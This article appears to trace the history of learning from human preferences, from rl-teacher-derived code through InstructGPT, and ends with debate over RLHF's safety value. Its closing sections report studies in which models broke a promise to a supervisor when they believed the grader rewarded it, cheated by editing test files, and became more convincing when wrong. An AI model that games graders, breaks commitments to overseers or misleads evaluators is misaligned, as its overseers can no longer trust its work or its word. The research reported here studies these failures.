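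With 100 clips, comparing every pair would take 4,950 answers. Placing the clips one at a time in a perfectly balanced tree takes at most 573, and a red-black tree may need a few more. The finished order supplies the remaining answers, because if A beats B and B beats C, nobody has to compare A with C.

The saving over the 2017 method is less clear, because that method never compared every pair. It could use 573 answers to compare 1,146 different clips, while the tree would use them to sort 100. Sorting also spreads mistakes, because a wrong answer in a clip's first comparison puts it in the wrong half of the order and makes many of the implied answers wrong too. If a person gets 5 percent of comparisons wrong, a clip that takes six comparisons to place has about a 26 percent chance of at least one wrong answer. The README includes no figures for how much labelling the tree saved.

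### Letting people say how much better a clip is

The second likely descendant is an Australian research project. Cao and colleagues link to the kaichiuwong repository as the code for their 2020 paper. The repository's README shares rl-teacher's opening text but doesn't mention rl-teacher, so the project probably reused the code, but this is unproven.

Cao and colleagues objected that a person could answer only "left", "right" or "equal". They replaced these answers with a number between 0 and 1, which becomes the weight μ₁ in the training loss. A label of 1 always pushes the two clips' predicted totals further apart. A label of 0.65 trains the predictor to give the first clip a 65 percent chance of being preferred, which happens when its total is about 0.62 higher than the second clip's.

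The algorithm they published, however, uses synthetic labels. The program scales the better clip's reward between the 10th and 90th percentiles of all clip rewards, then converts the result to a strength between 0.5 and 1. If those percentiles are 0 and 100, a clip worth 90 that narrowly beats one worth 89 gets a strength of 0.95, but a clip worth 30 that clearly beats one worth 0 gets only 0.65. The strength therefore measures how good the winning clip is, although the paper describes it as showing how much better that clip is than the other.

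The researchers tested this on Walker, Hopper, Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant, with 700 or 1,400 labels per run. With 1,400 labels, Swimmer scored about 350, compared with 300 for ordinary three-way answers and 150 for RL on the standard reward. Cheetah reached about 4,000, compared with 3,000 to 3,500 for the other two methods. On Hopper, all the methods scored about the same.

They then trained a simple regression model on the early labels and used it to predict some of the later ones. Predicting 30 percent of the labels reduced the number needed from humans from 1,400 to 980, and scores were similar or better on every robot except Cheetah. Predicting half of them lowered performance to about the level of ordinary RL. The researchers estimated that the 420 fewer human labels saved seven minutes, assuming one second per answer. At the three to five seconds that contractors averaged in 2017, the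 saving would be 21 to 35 minutes.

These results are weak evidence of what would happen with human labelers. The paper calls the labels human inputs and describes an interface for collecting them, but its published algorithm gives the predictor information about the true reward that a person watching a clip would not have. That could explain much of the improvement over three-way answers.

### Implementations that did not start from rl-teacher

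Matthew Rahtz wrote his reproduction separately. In spring 2020, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley restructured it as *learning-from-human-preferences*, with Cody Wild doing most of the work. The Berkeley version puts the reward predictor inside a wrapper around the environment, so the agent receives predicted rewards as if they came from the environment. Any RL algorithm that works with OpenAI Gym can then learn from comparisons without modification. Users can also collect comparisons in one session and train on them later. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the last change as July 2021.

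Researchers can now try the method with newer tools. The Python library imitation includes a tutorial, *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons on Atari*, which uses the game Asteroids. Its code restarts the game whenever it ends, so every episode is the same length. This addresses the problem Christiano and colleagues had with Hopper, where the end of an episode could reveal the task. *DIY RLHF* also provides code for the whole process in Atari games.

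In recent work on clips, researchers still try to get more information from each judgement, as Harms did with the tree. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that lets people compare groups of clips. The program sorts similar behaviours into clusters and displays them as a branching chart. The user picks two groups, can move clips between them, and chooses the better group. The program suggests what to compare next, but the user can ignore the suggestions.

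In simulations on six robot tasks, this raised the final reward by 69 percent over pairwise comparison. In a separate evaluation, experts produced 87 percent more preferences with the new interface. One judgement about two groups yields many preferences, so the 87 percent increase does not by itself show that people taught the robots better.

### From video clips to text

Ibarz and colleagues called the 2017 paper the direct predecessor of their 2018 work on Atari. They noted that comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per person per hour, so they first trained the agent to imitate an expert's games and then used comparisons to improve its play. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. On Montezuma's Revenge, where random play almost never earns points, comparisons alone produced no progress. Language models are now commonly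 trained in the same order, with imitation first and comparisons second.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They began with GPT-2, an OpenAI model that had learned to write by predicting text from the internet. People read four possible continuations of a passage and chose the best. About 5,000 choices were enough to make the model's writing more cheerful or more descriptive. The models trained to summarize used 60,000 choices and mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. The researchers suspected that copying was rated well because their labellers relied on simple rules of thumb.

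For text, the reward model gives one score for the whole answer instead of a reward for each step. The preference formula is the same, except that it uses the scores of two answers instead of the total rewards of two clips.

A pretrained model also has something to lose. A robot that starts from random movements has no skills to forget, but a language model trained only to raise its score can drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty:

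reward = score − β × ln(π / ρ)

Here π is the probability the model in training gives its answer, ρ is the probability the original model gives the same answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens (the words or parts of words that the model produces one at a time), and training has doubled the probability of each. The logarithm is then 50 × 0.693, or about 34.7. With β at 0.02, the penalty lowers the score by 0.69, so the change raises the total score only if the reward model rates the new answer more than 0.69 higher.

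The penalty partly replaces the continued labelling used for the robots, because a model that stays close to its starting point mostly writes the kind of text that people have already judged. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues found that as they weakened the penalty, the predicted reward kept rising but people eventually liked the summaries less, which is the same kind of failure as the endless Pong rallies. People preferred summaries from their model trained with a suitable penalty to those from a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries.

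In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method from summaries to general instructions and introduced InstructGPT. Contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked between four and nine of its answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons, whereas choosing between two produces only one. Labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. OpenAI used much the same procedure to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

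| | Christiano and colleagues | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people judge | Short video clips | Continuations and summaries | Summaries | Answers to instructions |
| Form of judgement | Better of two | Best of four | Better of two | Ranking of four to nine |
| Starting point | Untrained network | GPT-2 | Model trained on human summaries | GPT-3 trained on example answers |
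| RL algorithm | TRPO or A2C | PPO | PPO | PPO |
| Penalty for drifting | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Later methods have replaced even the parts that stayed the same up to 2022. Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model or RL. For programming and similar tasks, companies now also use RL with automatic graders, such as tests that check whether code works, which are again rewards written by hand.

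There is no evidence that Ibarz's, Ziegler's, Stiennon's or Ouyang's team used rl-teacher's code. Much of that code handles video of robots and would have been useless for text. Christiano later recalled that he and Alec Radford tried a language-model prototype in mid-2017, around the time of rl-teacher's release, but did not find it promising enough to scale up. The team that Geoffrey Irving started in 2018 had to build significant infrastructure for language models.

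The people involved are much easier to trace. Tom Brown, who hosted rl-teacher, co-wrote the 2019 paper with Christiano and Amodei. Christiano and Amodei also worked on the 2020 paper, and Christiano and Leike worked on InstructGPT.

### Whether the work helped safety

By 2023, people concerned about AI risk disagreed about whether RLHF had served the safety purpose behind the 2017 work. Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Before 2017, he wrote, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations, so they were not interested in the harder problems that would arise if it worked, such as people being unable to judge the consequences of an AI's actions. He argued that a working system made it possible to study those problems, and that more ambitious proposals, such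 as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need a reward learned from costly human judgements.

Critics replied that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. One commenter on the post called RLHF nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought that a chatbot trained to imitate good dialogues would have had a similar effect, and that ChatGPT succeeded more because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how much the models had improved. The commenter later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as an example of what happened without RLHF, relying on another user's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

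InstructGPT is better evidence, and it partly supports the critics. Labellers preferred models trained with RLHF to models that had only imitated example answers, so the method did improve the product. It is much harder to determine how much of ChatGPT's popularity came from that improvement, because OpenAI also made it free and gave it a simple chat interface.

The two sides were closer on the size of the effect than their language suggested. The commenter put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 percent. The reply estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed very advanced AI by one to four weeks. The commenter expected more harm, because this money would go more directly towards such systems and might intensify a race between companies. These are guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and neither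 side had data to settle them.

Christiano also argued that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway. Another commenter objected that this would cancel the safety benefit as well as the harm. The reply was that doing something sooner, and in a different way, still matters. That is reasonable, but it applies equally to the commercial acceleration. The dispute therefore depends on whether safety researchers made good use of the extra time they had with working systems.

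### Whether it teaches models to please their evaluators

Another criticism is that RLHF teaches a model to produce whatever its evaluators approve of, so the model may behave well only when it is being evaluated. Christiano accepted that RLHF can hide problems whose results look fine, but noted that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train a model with weak evaluators and check its answers with stronger ones.

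Reward-seeking is hard to test for because a model that aims to please the grader behaves the same as one that aims to do the task properly whenever the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one behaviour while OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite, and in the other copy's documents these preferences were swapped. If the model's behaviour follows the grader in both cases, the model is reward-seeking.

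*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needs the tool to finish a programming task. An early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

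The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any of the documents. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its word, even though the same documents said that leadership preferred finishing the task. Tests of harmless programming habits, such as using single or double quotation marks, gave similar results. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and leadership, but its choices between users and leadership changed comparatively little.

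This is good evidence that RL can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks earns reward. It is weaker evidence against RLHF, because the run focused on capabilities and the documents described an automatic code grader, not people comparing answers. The study also covers only one run, mostly on short programming tasks. Wen and colleagues tested the criticism of human feedback more directly. They found that training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing, but their experiment does not show whether the model was thinking about its evaluators.

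Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with RL to pass programming tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On one measure of programming style, the cheating version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The shifts for Kimi K2.5 were smaller, at 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. Neither model's rewards involved human judgements, so replacing human evaluators with written tests does not remove the problem.
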